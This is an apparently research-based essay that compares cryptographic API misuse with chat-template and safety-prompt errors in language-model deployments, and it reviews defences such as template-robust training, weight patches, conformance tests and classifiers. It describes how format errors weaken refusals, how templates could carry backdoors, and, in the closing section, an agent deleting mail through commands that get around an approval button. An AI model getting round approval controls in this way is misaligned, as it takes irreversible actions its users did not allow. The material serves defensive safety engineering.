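Long before chat models, security researchers studied a similar problem, in which sound encryption software fails to protect data because developers connect it to their programs incorrectly. Developers control such software through its programming interface (API), the functions and settings it offers to other programs. Researchers call it API misuse when a developer breaks the interface's rules. *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017) cites a study of publicly listed vulnerabilities that traced more than 80% of the cryptography-related ones to errors in applications.

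This research goes further than the surveys of language-model applications. Some teams tested whether a mistake removed the protection, and Acar and colleagues ran an experiment on which interfaces lead to fewer mistakes.

### A check that looks switched on

SSL, whose newer versions are called TLS, encrypts the connection between a program and a server. Encryption is of little use if the server belongs to an attacker, so the server first presents a certificate. The program should check that a trusted authority signed the certificate and that it names the server the program meant to reach.

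In 2012, Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues tested these certificate checks in software other than web browsers for their paper *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*. They diverted each program's connection to their own server, which offered three bad certificates. Two were not signed by any authority, and of these one had the right server name and the other a wrong one. The third came from a real authority but belonged to a different domain. A correct program refuses all three. When a program connected anyway, the team examined its code or behaviour to find the cause.

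The programs that failed included Amazon's Java library for its cloud service, payment code from Amazon and PayPal, and Chase bank's Android app. The team didn't choose the programs at random, so the results don't give a general misuse rate. The SSL libraries these programs relied on were mostly correct.

Amazon's PHP payment code shows how a check in a correct library can end up switched off. The code used curl, a popular data-transfer library with separate settings for checking the signature and the name. The signature setting, VERIFYPEER, takes true or false. The name setting, VERIFYHOST, looks similar but took a number.

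| VERIFYHOST in 2012 | What curl checked | Valid certificate for another server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing about the name | Accepted |
| 1 | That the certificate contained some name | Accepted |
| 2 (the default) | That the name matched the server | Refused |

Amazon's developers set both options to true, apparently to make sure both checks were on. For VERIFYHOST, true became 1, which disabled the name check they meant to enable. If they had left the line out, the default would have protected their customers. Payments still went through over an encrypted connection with no error, but an attacker on the network with a valid certificate for any domain could read them.

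PayPal made the same mistake while correcting another. An earlier version of its PHP payment code set both settings to false, and the version released on 27 April 2012 changed both to true.

A test that connects to the real server passes whether the name check is on or off. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that developers had tried many of the programs only with the expected certificate. Similarly, a developer who tests a chat model only with harmless questions would not notice if a misconfiguration had removed its safety behaviour.

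### Unsafe defaults in Android apps

Egele, Brumley and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications*, built a tool that analyses apps without running them. It traces keys and similar values through an app's code to the encryption functions that use them, then checks the app against six rules. The tool successfully analysed 11,748 apps that used cryptography, and 10,327 of them (88%) broke at least one rule.

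| Mistake | Apps | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ECB mode, used by default | 5,656 | 48% |
| Same encryption key every time | 3,644 | 31% |
| ECB mode, requested by name | 2,000 | 17% |
| Same starting value every time in CBC mode | 1,932 | 16% |
| Too few rounds when turning a password into a key | 1,636 | 14% |
| Same seed every time for random numbers | 1,629 | 14% |
| Same salt (a value mixed into passwords) every time | 1,574 | 13% |

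ECB and CBC are ways to encrypt a message that is longer than one block, the fixed amount of data that a cipher handles at a time. If *M*ᵢ is a block of the message, *C*ᵢ is the encrypted block and *E* is the cipher with key *K*, then

$$\text{ECB: } C_i = E_K(M_i) \qquad\qquad \text{CBC: } C_i = E_K(M_i \oplus C_{i-1})$$

where ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit and *C*₀ is a random starting value. In ECB, equal blocks give equal results, so anyone who sees the encrypted text can tell which parts of the message repeat. CBC hides the repetition. Both modes produce scrambled text that decrypts correctly, so a developer who tests only for that won't notice the difference.

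Android's standard library used ECB whenever a developer asked for a cipher such as AES without naming a mode, and the documentation did not mention this. About three-quarters of the apps that used ECB did so through this default. A safer default would have removed the most common mistake, but even if every use of ECB had disappeared, 62% of the apps would still have broken at least one other rule, because only 3,033 broke the ECB rule alone.

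Developers also made new mistakes while fixing old ones. Egele and colleagues followed one password manager through two years of changes. The app first encrypted data in ECB mode, then switched to CBC mode with the same starting value every time. Later versions used random starting values, but from a generator not meant for cryptography.

The 88% figure does not mean that attackers could break 88% of the apps. In *To Fix or Not to Fix*, Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2022) cite a range of 87% to 96% from studies like this one, but object that those studies did not check whether the findings were valid or how serious they were. Help Net Security's *Popular Android apps are rife with cryptographic vulnerabilities* describes a later project that checked some findings by hand. Of 28 apps, 14 were open to attack, although some of the attacks first required extra privileges on the phone.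 If those 28 were typical, the true share would be between a third and two-thirds.

Fahl and colleagues met a similar objection in 2012, when they analysed how Android apps check certificates. In Threatpost's *Research Shows Serious Problems With Android App SSL Implementations*, the security researcher Jon Oberheide pointed out that an app may contain code that skips the check but use it only for debugging. His objection applies to the counts of missing system messages, but not to the tests by Georgiev and colleagues, in which the programs connected to the false server. *Rethinking SSL Development in an Appified World*, a follow-up by Fahl, Harbach and colleagues, extended the 2012 analysis to iPhone apps to look for the causes of faulty checks.

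### How curl changed its setting

Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, rejected the criticism of VERIFYHOST in *libcurl claimed to be dangerous* (2012), partly because nobody had objected to the setting in more than ten years. The lack of objections is weak evidence that developers understood the setting, because those who set it incorrectly still had working connections and saw no problem to report.

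Stenberg's team changed the setting anyway. From version 7.28.1, released on 20 November 2012, curl returned an error if a program set VERIFYHOST to 1, and kept the previous value. Another developer objected on the project's mailing list that people who do not read the documentation might also ignore the error. Stenberg (2012) replied that the setting would then stay at its default of 2. The new design therefore protected even developers who ignored the error. According to curl's documentation, 1 has had the same effect as 2 since version 7.66.0, so setting the option to true now does what Amazon's developers seem to have wanted.

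The change inconvenienced some users. In *CURL >= 7.28.1 no longer support value 1 for CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST*, blueness (2012) reported in December that PHP built with the new version of curl lost the first characters of some web pages. All three people who tried to reproduce the fault succeeded.

Removing the accidental mistake did not stop developers from switching the checks off on purpose. curl has checked certificates by default since 2002, but Stenberg reports in *disabling cert checks* (2025) that a GitHub search in February 2025 for code that sets VERIFYPEER to FALSE returned about 140,000 repositories. A search for the same setting with value 0 returned 153,000 more matches, and the same search returned 181,000 a year later. These numbers are not a misuse rate, because some of the code runs only in certain conditions and Stenberg did not count the projects that leave the checks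 on. The problem also affects commercial products. A vulnerability published in 2024 concerned Google's Nest devices, which had skipped the check on some requests.

Stenberg concludes that curl's interface is not to blame for disabled checks. That is probably right for most of these cases, since FALSE unambiguously switches a check off. But the confusing number caused the mistakes at Amazon and PayPal, and a change to the interface made that kind of mistake harmless.

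Developers usually switch off the certificate check because it blocks connections they need. A test server's name may not match the one on its certificate, for example, or the certificate may have expired. Georgiev and colleagues advise developers to add the test certificate to a temporary list of trusted ones, so that nobody has to remember to switch the check back on. They suspect that someone at Chase forgot to switch it back on, since the bank's app contained replacement code that returned without checking the server's certificate.

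Some developers have no easy alternative to skipping certificate checks. A reader of Stenberg's 2025 post worked on a device that had no list of trusted certificate authorities and no way to add one, so its software could not perform the checks. The team has since added a way to upload a certificate, but customers have to turn on the name check themselves.

### Errors that software hides

Certificate checks also failed because libraries reported problems in ways that developers missed. OpenSSL, a widely used SSL library, could return a success code for a connection with a bad certificate and record the problem in a separate field. Trillian, a messaging program, never read that field, so it accepted any certificate. GnuTLS, another library, returned a negative number for some errors and zero for others, including untrusted signatures. The text browser Lynx checked for untrusted signatures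 only when the number was negative, so it missed them.

Java's standard SSL library had a fault closer to the vLLM bug that left out Kimi K2's assistant label. One of its interfaces checked the server's name only if a particular field contained "HTTPS", and skipped the check without an error if the field was empty. In both cases the empty or missing value was valid for some other use, so the software accepted it.

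The Java fault spread through layers of other software. Version 3 of Apache HttpClient, a library for web requests, used the unsafe interface and did not check names itself. Version 4 fixed this, but years later several popular frameworks still included version 3. Amazon's cloud library used one of those frameworks and so had the same fault. Developers of applications built on such layers may not know which SSL code they are using. Corrected chat templates can be slow to spread for a similar reason.

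Clear errors and warnings are better than silence, but they don't always lead developers to fix the problem properly. Georgiev and colleagues quote a developer who kept getting an untrusted-certificate error and asked how to make the program accept any certificate. Python's documentation warned in a bright pink box that its main web library did not check certificates, but developers of security-critical software used the library anyway.

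### An experiment with 256 developers

Acar and colleagues assigned developers to one of five Python encryption libraries, because surveys of existing code cannot easily separate the effect of an interface from the skill of the people who choose it. They recruited people who had contributed to Python projects on GitHub, and 256 finished the study with usable answers. The assignment was random at first, but the team later assigned more people to the groups with the most dropouts.

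Some participants worked on encryption with a single shared key. Others worked on public-key encryption, which uses a separate key for decryption, and also had to check a certificate. Two reviewers assessed whether each solution worked and, if so, whether it was secure.

| Library | Designed to be easy to use | Working code | Security of the working code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PyCrypto | No | Among the best | Among the worst |
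| M2Crypto | No | Worse than PyCrypto | Among the worst |
| cryptography.io | Yes | Among the best | Good with a shared key, poor with public keys |
| Keyczar | Yes | Worse than PyCrypto | Best |
| PyNaCl | Yes | Fairly good | Good |

Simpler interfaces led to safer code, mainly because they left developers with fewer decisions. With PyCrypto, developers choose a cipher and a mode, and ECB is used if they don't specify a mode. In PyNaCl both are already set, so a developer can't choose ECB.

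The results for cryptography.io suggest that the interface matters more than the library's general quality. The library has a simple layer for shared-key encryption, with no security settings to choose. Some of the public-key tasks need a lower layer where the developer must choose several settings, and the library's security results were poor there. The public-key tasks were also harder, which may explain part of the difference.

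Having example code available was one of the best predictors of whether a solution worked, and it made up for a complicated interface, but it did not make solutions secure. One likely reason is that PyCrypto's documentation called the old DES cipher secure and did not warn about ECB. Google's sample code for its AdMob advertising service also switched off certificate checks, so developers who copied it were unprotected.

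Keyczar's high security score leaves out most of its public-key solutions, because only 13.7% of them worked and the reviewers did not assess the security of the rest. People assigned to Keyczar were also about half as likely to complete all the tasks as those assigned to PyCrypto. Outside an experiment, a developer who gives up on a safe library may switch to a less safe one.

Across all the libraries, about 20% of the working solutions were insecure even though the developer believed they were secure. A background in security made a significant difference to security, but experience with Python did not. The instructions had told participants that the app's users might work in dangerous places and have their devices seized, so developers who are thinking only about a deadline would probably do worse.

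The team compared whole libraries, so it could not fully separate the effect of the interface from that of the documentation. Its questionnaire drew partly on Matthew Green and Matthew Smith's guidelines for security interfaces, and no library scored as highly usable.

Two earlier studies that Acar and colleagues review also support simpler interfaces. One examined 100 popular questions about Java cryptography on Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers, and traced most of the problems to complicated interfaces rather than a lack of knowledge. The other compared two web applications built to the same specification with different frameworks. Protections that the framework applied automatically improved security, but developers often forgot the ones they had to add themselves. A deployer who has to remember to add a safety prompt could forget it in the same way.

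### Code written by language models

Language models now write much of the code that connects programs to libraries, including the code that connects applications to other language models. In *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*, Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025) studied the mistakes models make when writing this code. The team took Python and Java code from GitHub, removed either the name of a library function or the values passed to it, and had three coding models, StarCoder-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and GitHub Copilot, fill the gap.

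The researchers labelled 6,701 misuses by hand and sorted them into four types. The model chose a real function that did not suit the task, invented a function or setting, left out something the code needed, or added something unnecessary. Invented functions are the easiest to catch because the program normally stops with an error when it reaches one. An omitted setting is more dangerous if the library has an unsafe default, since the program may run normally without it.

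Zhuo and colleagues cite two earlier studies of interface misuse. In one, GPT-4 misused an interface in 62% of its answers to programming questions about 18 Java interfaces. In the other, models misused interfaces in about half of a set of security-related Java tasks. Current coding agents are far more capable than any of these models, so the rates are probably out of date.

More capable coding models can still misuse programming interfaces, partly because they learn from public code, which contains many examples of disabled certificate checks. Libraries and chat templates also change after a model's training ends, so a model could write code that is correct only for an older format. Reading the current documentation first may prevent this, if the documentation is right.

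Language models can also check code for misuse. Galappaththi, Ribeiro and Nadi (2025), in *Detecting and Fixing API Misuses of Data Science Libraries Using Large Language Models*, tested this on 38 misuses and their corrected versions. When the researchers supplied the relevant documentation and details of the data, the best model reached an *F*₁ score of 61% at detecting misuses and fixed 51% of them. When a model had to look up this information itself, the detection score fell to 49% and the share fixed fell to 39%. Clear documentation of an interface's rules therefore helps automated reviewers as well as people.

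### Where refusal differs from cryptography

A certificate check has an exact specification, so a program that accepts even one certificate belonging to the wrong server has a fault. One harmful answer from a language model is much weaker evidence of a fault, because a model can give harmful answers even with its safety prompt in place. In the maths experiment by Lyu and colleagues, the fine-tuned Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 1.08% of requests with the prompt and 11.00% without it.

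If *p* is the harmful-response rate, the chance of seeing no harmful answers in *n* independent requests is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a model gives harmful answers to 11% of requests, a test with 26 requests has a less than 5% chance of missing the problem. But at a rate of 1.08%, the same test would produce at least one harmful answer about a quarter of the time, so a tester who treated every harmful answer as a sign of a missing prompt would raise many false alarms. Smaller losses take much more testing to detect. Gemma-2-2B's rate rose from 11.56% to 14.50% without its template, and a tester would need about 2,000 independent requests in each format for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

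Unlike refusal, the input format can be specified exactly. A program can compare the tokens sent to a model with the developer's reference, much as curl compares the name on a certificate with the server's name. Experience from cryptography therefore applies more directly to template errors than to the harmful answers that result from them.

Correcting the integration also restores less protection in a language model than in a program that uses an SSL library. The SSL libraries were sound, so using them properly restored full protection, but fine-tuning may already have weakened a model's refusals.

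The two kinds of fault also cause harm in different circumstances. An unchecked certificate does damage only if an attacker can interfere with the connection. That may never happen, but if it does, the protection fails completely. A model with a faulty template may still refuse most harmful requests, but anyone who can type a question can get one of the harmful answers it does give.

Deployers also have better reasons to change a model's safety settings than developers have to skip a certificate check. A payment program should never skip the check, because it could then send card details to an unknown server. Meta removed Llama 2's default safety prompt because the model was refusing too many harmless requests, and a company that studies malware may need answers that a shop's chatbot should not give. Software cannot determine from a missing safety prompt whether the deployer left it out by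 mistake or on purpose.

For certificate settings, Georgiev and colleagues suggest stating the consequence in plain words, such as "Anyone can impersonate the server," and asking developers to accept it. An accurate warning for a missing safety prompt is harder to write, because omitting the prompt can have very different effects even on the original and fine-tuned versions of one model, as it did for Llama 2.

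## Designs that keep safety when integration goes wrong

An accurate warning about a missing safety prompt is hard to write, but developers can limit the damage in other ways. They can train a model so that its refusals depend less on the input format, build serving software that stops when something is missing, test a deployment before users reach it, or put separate safeguards around the model.

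### Safety training in more than one format

Lyu and colleagues suggest varying the template during safety training, so that a model keeps refusing when the template changes but still responds to a safety prompt. In one experiment, they trained Llama 2 on the maths problems in the plain chat template, with the refusal examples added, and served it with the Alpaca chat template. The harmful-response rate on DirectHarm4 was 3.50%, compared with 20.50% without the refusal examples. For harmful requests written like maths problems, the rate fell only from 52% to 28%. Refusal examples in one template therefore gave some protection in another, but less against unfamiliar kinds of request. Each figure for training with the refusal examples comes from a single run.

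Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a more direct method in *DeShortcut-Align*. They studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and tracked one through safety training with reinforcement learning. During the first 40 training steps, the gap between its safety with and without the template widened, which suggests it was learning to treat the template as a cue for safe replies. The gap then narrowed, but the model refused more and more harmless requests, apparently because it had begun to react to alarming words.

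To reduce the dependence on the template, the team has the model process each training example twice. The second time, a mask stops it from attending to the template tokens. In the supervised stage, the training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi(y \mid x) \;-\; \alpha \log \pi(y \mid x_{\text{masked}})$$

where *x* is the full prompt, *y* is the safe reply, *π* is the probability the model gives to that reply, and *α* sets the weight of the masked version. The model does well only if it would also give the safe reply without seeing the template. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the masked term applies only to replies that a judge has rated safe. The team also adds harmless requests that contain the alarming words, each with a helpful answer, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse on the words alone.

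With the method, models with 7 and 14 billion weights lost up to 72% less safety when the template was removed, and unnecessary refusals fell by over 58%. If Llama-3.2-3B got the full 72% reduction, removing the template would raise its harmful-response rate by 6.6 percentage points instead of 23.5. That is the best case, and Liu and colleagues did not test that model.

The main doubt is whether the protection extends to other faults. Masking imitates a missing template, but real errors can also double a token or insert another model's markers. When Lin and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B to tolerate a stray space, it remained vulnerable to other stray characters. The second pass also makes training require more computation. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *ChatBug* that adversarial training, a broader approach, made models much less vulnerable to altered templates but significantly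 reduced their performance.

Refusal can depend on the template even in a model that learned about safety during pretraining, at least in models with up to 3 billion weights. Minder and colleagues replaced the special assistant token with a standard template's label, both in the models they had pretrained on moral reflections and in ordinary ones. Resistance to jailbreaks collapsed in all of them, and the models pretrained on reflections lost the most. Their choices in multiple-choice tests of values barely changed.

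An easier option for a deployer who fine-tunes a finished model is to mix some of the original safety examples into the new data. When Minder and colleagues trained their models further on 60,000 examples from chemistry education, the rate of harmful responses to direct requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. When they included 3,000 of the original safety examples, it stayed at about 2%. But deployers of open-weights models often don't have the developer's safety data and would have to write or find their own. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) recommends matching safety examples to the style of the fine-tuning data, because models become more vulnerable to harmful requests written in the style they were fine-tuned on.

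All these methods are research proposals that someone must apply during training. The same is true of changing or mixing formats during fine-tuning, as in "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing".

### Protecting the words of a refusal during fine-tuning

Another approach, PACT, limits how far fine-tuning can change the words that start and sustain a refusal (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026, *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*). Its "safety tokens" are words in the model's replies, such as "I", "cannot" and "but", rather than the special tokens of a chat template.

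To find them, the team gave harmful requests to a chat model and its base model and compared their predictions at each point in the chat model's safe reply. For each token *v* in the vocabulary, the score is the average difference

$$d(v) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p_{\text{chat}}(v) - p_{\text{base}}(v)\,\big]$$

and the 50 tokens with the highest scores become the safety tokens. Making these tokens more likely in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B lowered its harmful-response rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, and blocking them raised it to 41.5%. Doing the same to 50 random tokens changed the rate by at most 1.5 points.

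During fine-tuning, PACT penalizes the model when its probabilities for the safety tokens move away from those of the original chat model. The probabilities of other tokens can change freely, so the model can still learn its task. The original model also processes the training examples, and a harmful example could make it less likely to refuse. PACT therefore combines the original model's normal predictions with predictions it makes without the user's request, from only the assistant header and the reply so far.

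The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. The safety figures are harmful-response rates on HarmBench, where the original model's rate was 7.0%.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful responses, ordinary | Harmful responses, PACT | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, PACT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School maths, 10% harmful examples | 94.5% | 29.5% | 81.65% | 80.89% |
| Sentiment, 10% harmful | 95.0% | 20.5% | 95.87% | 92.78% |
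| News topics, 10% harmful | 95.0% | 13.5% | 89.90% | 89.10% |
| News topics, none harmful | 8.0% | 6.0% | 90.90% | 88.60% |

The last row is closest to an honest deployer's situation. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless news data did little damage, so PACT had little to prevent, and it lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. PACT might be more useful for the harmless data sets that badly damage refusal, but the team tested harmless data only on the news task.

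Protecting a small set of tokens also accounts for less of the benefit than the paper's title suggests. On the news task with harmful data, a penalty on the whole vocabulary gave a rate of 73.0%. Restricting the penalty to the safety tokens lowered it to 69.0%, and weighting the most important of those tokens more heavily lowered it to 51.5%. Adding the predictions made without the user's request then cut it to 10.5%. A final adjustment, which improved another benchmark, raised it to 13.5%.

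Those predictions rely on the assistant header, so a deployer who fine-tunes with the wrong template could make PACT preserve the original model's behaviour in the wrong format. Wang and colleagues tested neither that case nor serving the finished model with a faulty template.

### Patching a model after fine-tuning

Many organisations download models that someone else has fine-tuned, so they have no control over the training. For them, Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, propose a small add-on to the weights that needs no further training. The developer of the patch uses harmful and harmless requests to find a refusal direction *v* for each layer of the original chat model. The patch then changes certain weight matrices *W* in that layer by

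$$\Delta W = \lambda\, v\,(v^{\top} W)$$

The part of the layer's output that lies along *v* grows by a factor of 1 + *λ*, and the rest stays the same. With *λ* at 0.2, the value for the smaller models, the model's signal of harm becomes 20% stronger in each patched matrix. For a small model, finding *v* takes one or two minutes on a single older AI chip. The same patch fits every model fine-tuned from that original, and a deployer can remove it at any time.

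Han and Takahashi tested it on four families of publicly available models. In the table, a higher safety score means the model gave fewer harmful answers, and a higher acceptance score means it refused fewer harmless requests.

| Family | Safety: original | Safety: fine-tuned | Safety: patched | Acceptance: original | Acceptance: fine-tuned | Acceptance: patched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
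| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 46.4 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.6 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 35.1 | 31.3 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 55.0 | 52.7 | 58.3 | 44.6 | 41.1 | 33.5 |

The patch raised the average safety score in every family but also made the models refuse more harmless requests, most of all in the largest family. In two of the families, the fine-tuned models were on average no less safe than the original, so a deployer who patched every download would often add refusals without repairing any loss of safety. Three of the eight Llama-3.2-1B models did worse overall with the patch, by 1.1 to 2.0 points on a combined score for safety, resistance to cyber misuse, acceptance and general ability.

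Part of the loss in acceptance came from the choice of harmless examples. For one of those three models, acceptance fell by 4.8 points with test-like harmless requests but rose by 1.2 points when everyday instructions replaced them.

The safety gains are uncertain because the three language models that judged the answers all agreed on only 22.4% of them. The headline scores use the majority verdict, but with a single judge, the average change in safety for the smaller models could switch from a gain to a loss. The test requests also came from the same benchmarks as the requests used to find the direction, so the patch may work less well on other kinds of harm.

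Han and Takahashi did not test the patch with faulty templates. They measured the direction at the end of correctly formatted prompts. The patch can only amplify a signal that the model produces, so it has less to amplify if a formatting error weakens that signal.

RESTA, another patch that changes the weights, gives a reason for caution. It did about as well overall as the Safety Direction Adapter on the Llama-3.2-1B models. But in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026), RESTA was among several repairs that left harmful-response rates of 40–70% when the format differed from the one they were set up for. The paper's own repair retrains the model after harmful fine-tuning. With the recommended template, it left rates between 2.1% and 11.1% across three model families, whichever template the harmful fine-tuning had used. The rates rose in at least one mismatched format, so the right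 template is still needed even with a repair designed to withstand template changes.

A removable patch can also be left out by mistake. If the serving software loads the model without it, users get the unpatched version without the software reporting an error. Because someone could misuse the same kind of direction to weaken refusals, Han and Takahashi plan a staged release.

### Interfaces that make the mistake visible

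A better interface can prevent an integration error, while training can only reduce its effects. Some of the measures in the table already exist, but their coverage is uneven.

| Measure | What exists now | What is still a proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ship the template with the weights | Most recent models on Hugging Face include one | Making all serving software use that copy |
| Accept structured messages instead of raw text | Hosted services and Hugging Face's formatting function | Making raw text a separate, clearly named option everywhere |
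| Stop if the template is missing | Hugging Face's library since version 4.44 | The same behaviour in other software |
| Stop if a required safety prompt is missing | Code checkers can flag calls with no system message | A stated requirement that serving software enforces |
| Warn when software shortens the input | Some software always keeps the system message | A warning that names the instructions removed |
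| Sign the template | Nothing routine when software loads a template | A signature that the software checks before loading |

Structured messages prevent many errors because shared code adds the special tokens. Researchers and users of base models still need to send raw text, but a function named for that purpose is harder to call by accident. A fault in the shared code affects every customer at once, as the missing assistant label did with Kimi K2 in vLLM, but shared code is still easier to test and correct than thousands of private copies.

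To fail closed, software must be able to check that what the model requires is present. For a template, it only has to check that a file exists. For a safety prompt, the person who fine-tuned and tested the model could record the prompt's exact text in the model's configuration. When the service starts, the software would build a sample prompt and check that it contains this text. The check has to match the exact text because the deployer's own system prompt may have replaced the safety prompt.

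If the safety prompt were missing, the service would stop with an error that gives the model's harmful-response rates with and without it. A deployer with a good reason to omit the prompt could set an option such as "run without safety prompt", which would tell the software that the omission is deliberate.

Chenail-Larcher and colleagues' detector does a simpler version of this check on source code. A team could run it on every code change to catch some omissions before deployment, but they would still need to check the finished prompt.

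Truncation needs a rule about what the software may remove. If the model's limit is *L* tokens, the protected instructions take up *s*, and the reply may need *r*, then the conversation can use at most

$$L - s - r$$

tokens. With a limit of 8,000, 400 tokens of instructions and 1,000 reserved for the reply, 6,600 remain. The software should shorten only the conversation and report what it removed. If the protected instructions and the reply don't fit by themselves, it should stop. A rule that the user states halfway through a conversation is harder to protect, because software first has to recognise it as a rule. A warning to the user after each summary would at least give them a chance to repeat it.

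To detect changes to a template after its release, the publisher can sign the file with a private key, and the serving software can check the signature with the matching public key. Any change to the file makes the check fail. Signing also helps detect deliberate tampering. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates* points out that chat templates are executable programs that someone who redistributes a model can tamper with. However, a signature does not show that the template is correct. Microsoft and Moonshot both published faulty templates, and a strict check would have rejected volunteers' corrected versions until the publisher signed a new template.

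Failing closed can turn a partial loss of safety into an outage, which is the usual objection to it. Operators can avoid most outages by running the check on a new version while the old one keeps serving users. A check that fails too often for trivial reasons is a bigger risk, because developers will look for a way to switch it off, as many have done with certificate checks.

### Testing a deployment before it starts

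A conformance test can compare a new deployment with the developer's reference in two ways. The one that takes less work is to compare tokens. The developer supplies sample conversations and the exact list of token IDs each should produce. The deployment formats the same conversations, and the test passes only if every ID matches.

The sample conversations should cover known faults. One could include a system prompt, another could include a tool call with no accompanying text, and a third could have enough old messages to force truncation. The test also has to capture the tokens just before they enter the model. In the vLLM case, formatting the prompts separately gave the right text, so a test of the template file alone would have passed while the service was dropping the assistant label. If a template inserts the current date, the test has to use a fixed date.

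The other way is to send harmful requests and count the harmful answers. Unlike a token comparison, this can reveal damaged weights, but it needs a sample large enough to rule out chance. If *p*₀ is the harmful-response rate of the correct deployment and *p*₁ is the rate with the fault, the number of requests needed is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

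The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the fault. The formula assumes the tester already knows *p*₀ accurately. If the tester has to measure both rates, each deployment needs roughly twice as many requests.

Budathoki and colleagues measured a rate of 12.18% for Llama-3.2-3B with its full template and 35.69% with the bare request. With these rates, the two terms inside the large brackets are 0.641 and 0.402, which add up to 1.043. Dividing that by the difference between the rates, 0.2351, gives 4.44, and squaring the result gives 19.7, or about 20 requests.

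When only the start and end tokens are missing, the rate is 16.38%. The sum is 0.952 and the difference is only 0.042, so the test needs about 514 requests. The next table shows the formula's results for all three of the team's models.

| Missing from the input | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start and end tokens | 514 | 510 | 60 |
| Role markers | 96 | 231 | 15 |
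| Whole template | 20 | 985 | 63 |

Comparing token lists catches each of these faults with a single conversation and no sampling, because even one missing marker makes the lists differ. It is also the only practical way to catch the faults that barely change Gemma's refusals.

Even the 20-request test would sometimes give the wrong result. A reasonable rule would be to raise an alarm if Llama gives six or more harmful answers. This rule would raise a false alarm on a correct deployment about 3% of the time, or almost once a month if the service restarts every day. It would miss a deployment without the template about 23% of the time. These figures assume that requests are independent and that the judge makes the same errors as in the original measurement.

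A better test uses a fixed set of requests and makes the model always choose its most likely token, so that repeated runs give nearly the same responses. The tester can then compare each response with the reference deployment's response to the same request. If the tester picks requests that the model normally refuses but answers when a known fault is present, a few dozen may be enough to detect those faults. But these requests may not reveal a new kind of fault.

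| Fault | Token comparison | Refusal test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing or doubled special token | Catches it | May need hundreds of requests |
| Missing safety prompt | Catches it if the reference includes the prompt | Needs about 22 requests for Llama 2 trained on maths |
| Rule lost when software shortens the conversation | Catches truncation if a test conversation is long enough | Misses it unless a test asks for what the rule forbids |
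| Refusals weakened by fine-tuning | Misses it | Catches a large loss |
| Wrong sampling settings | Misses it | May miss it |

Testers therefore do best to check the tokens first and measure refusal only once the tokens are correct. If the model still gives too many harmful answers, testers can look for damaged weights or wrong settings.

Summaries written during compaction are harder to compare because their wording varies from run to run. A test could instead search the shortened input for the exact text of each protected rule, but this works only if the software copies rules word for word.

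Comparing tokens with a reference at start-up does not seem to be a standard feature of serving software. The closest tools in use are the vendor verifiers, which check settings and ability but not refusal. Customers of a hosted service usually can't see the tokens, so the host would have to run the comparison and publish the result. The reference can also be wrong. For example, OpenAI's formatting library and the usual chat template for gpt-oss disagreed, and the publisher would have to settle which one matches the training data before anyone could use either as a standard.

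### Safeguards outside the model

A separate classifier can block harmful requests that the main model fails to refuse, or block its harmful answers. Hosted services already use such filters. A classifier has its own weights, so fine-tuning the main model does not weaken it.

Suppose a filter misses one harmful answer in ten. It would cut Llama-3.2-3B's rate of harmful answers from 35.69% to about 3.6% without a template, and from 12.18% to about 1.2% with the correct one. Omitting the template would still roughly triple the number of harmful answers that reach users. The real benefit could be smaller, because requests that cause errors in the main model may also cause errors in the filter.

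Classifiers are also sensitive to how developers connect them. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (2025) tested them on input that included retrieved documents, which many applications add to help the model answer. Adding five documents changed the verdicts of classifiers that check requests about 14% of the time for safe requests, and at a similar rate for unsafe ones. Harmless documents tended to push the verdict towards "safe", which reduced false alarms but also made classifiers miss more harmful requests. An application that sends the classifier the full prompt could therefore get less protection than one that sends only the user's question, but sending only the question would miss anything harmful in the documents.

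*UniGuard* (2026) applies multi-format training to the classifier. It rewrites each training case as a multi-turn conversation, a record of an agent's actions and a record of several agents working together, to teach the classifier to recognise the same harm in any of these formats. The approach is still at the research stage, and a developer who uses a different classifier has to find out which formats it supports.

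Many classifiers are language models with their own chat templates, so they can fail silently in the same ways as the model they protect. The connecting code can also send the wrong message to the classifier, or let an answer through when the classifier takes too long. A developer can apply the same remedies here by comparing the classifier's tokens with a reference, sending it a few harmful and harmless examples at start-up, and blocking the answer if the classifier returns no verdict. Blocking answers this way makes the service less available, and every classifier adds some delay and false alarms.

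For agents, enforced approval is the more dependable safeguard. For example, a mail program can hold every deletion until the user presses a button that the agent cannot press. Because this rule is part of the program, a faulty template or a poor summary cannot remove it.

Enforced approval works only if the agent has no other way to take the same action. OpenClaw could run commands on the user's computer, so a confirmation button in the mail program would not help if the agent could delete the messages with a command. The control has to be on the mail account itself, for example by letting the agent read messages but not delete them.

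Approval requests can also be badly designed. "Allow mail action?" gives the user much less information than "Delete 340 messages?" People who see dozens of requests an hour may start to approve them without reading, so it makes sense to ask only about actions that are hard to undo. When the harm is in the text of a chatbot's answer, approval does not help, and a classifier is the more useful backstop.

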